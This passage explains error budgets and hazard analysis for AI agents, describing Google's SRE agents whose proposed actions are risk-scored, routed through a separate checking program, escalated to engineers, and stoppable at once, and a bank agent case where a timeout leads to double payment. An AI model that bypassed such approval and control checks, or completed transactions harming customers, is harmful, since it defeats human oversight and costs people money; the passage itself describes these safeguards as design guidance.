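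Google combines them in the AI agents it uses to deal with faults in its own services. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, explains that software assesses the risk of each action an agent proposes, using inputs that include the remaining error budget, the time of day and any other incidents in progress. The agents act alone only in minor incidents, and a person must approve actions in critical ones. Whatever the budget, an agent cannot change a live system directly and must send its request to a separate program, which rehearses the action, checks that it is safe, and passes it to an engineer if the risk looks high. Engineers can also stop all the agents at once.

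An error budget suits failures that are frequent, minor and reversible. Frequent failures give engineers enough data to notice a change within the window. A failure is minor enough if the company could tolerate the whole month's allowance in a single minute, since a shared fault can cause that many failures that fast. It is reversible if the people affected will notice it and can undo it. For the bank's agent, slow replies and miscategorized purchases in a customer's budget probably qualify. Unconfirmed payments do not, because a customer may never notice a small one and may be unable to recover a large one.

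The bank should still do the hazard analysis before it decides which failures to budget for, because a failure that looks minor can lead to a serious one. In one case from Google's presentation on the banking agent, a slow connection causes the software linking the agent to the bank's systems to time out, but the agent may still try to complete the transaction. A customer who sees an error message might then try again and pay twice. The bank could meet its response-time target every month while this happened, so it would first have to make sure that a repeated request cannot cause a second payment. After that, a slow reply would be only an annoyance, and an error budget would be a sensible way to manage it.
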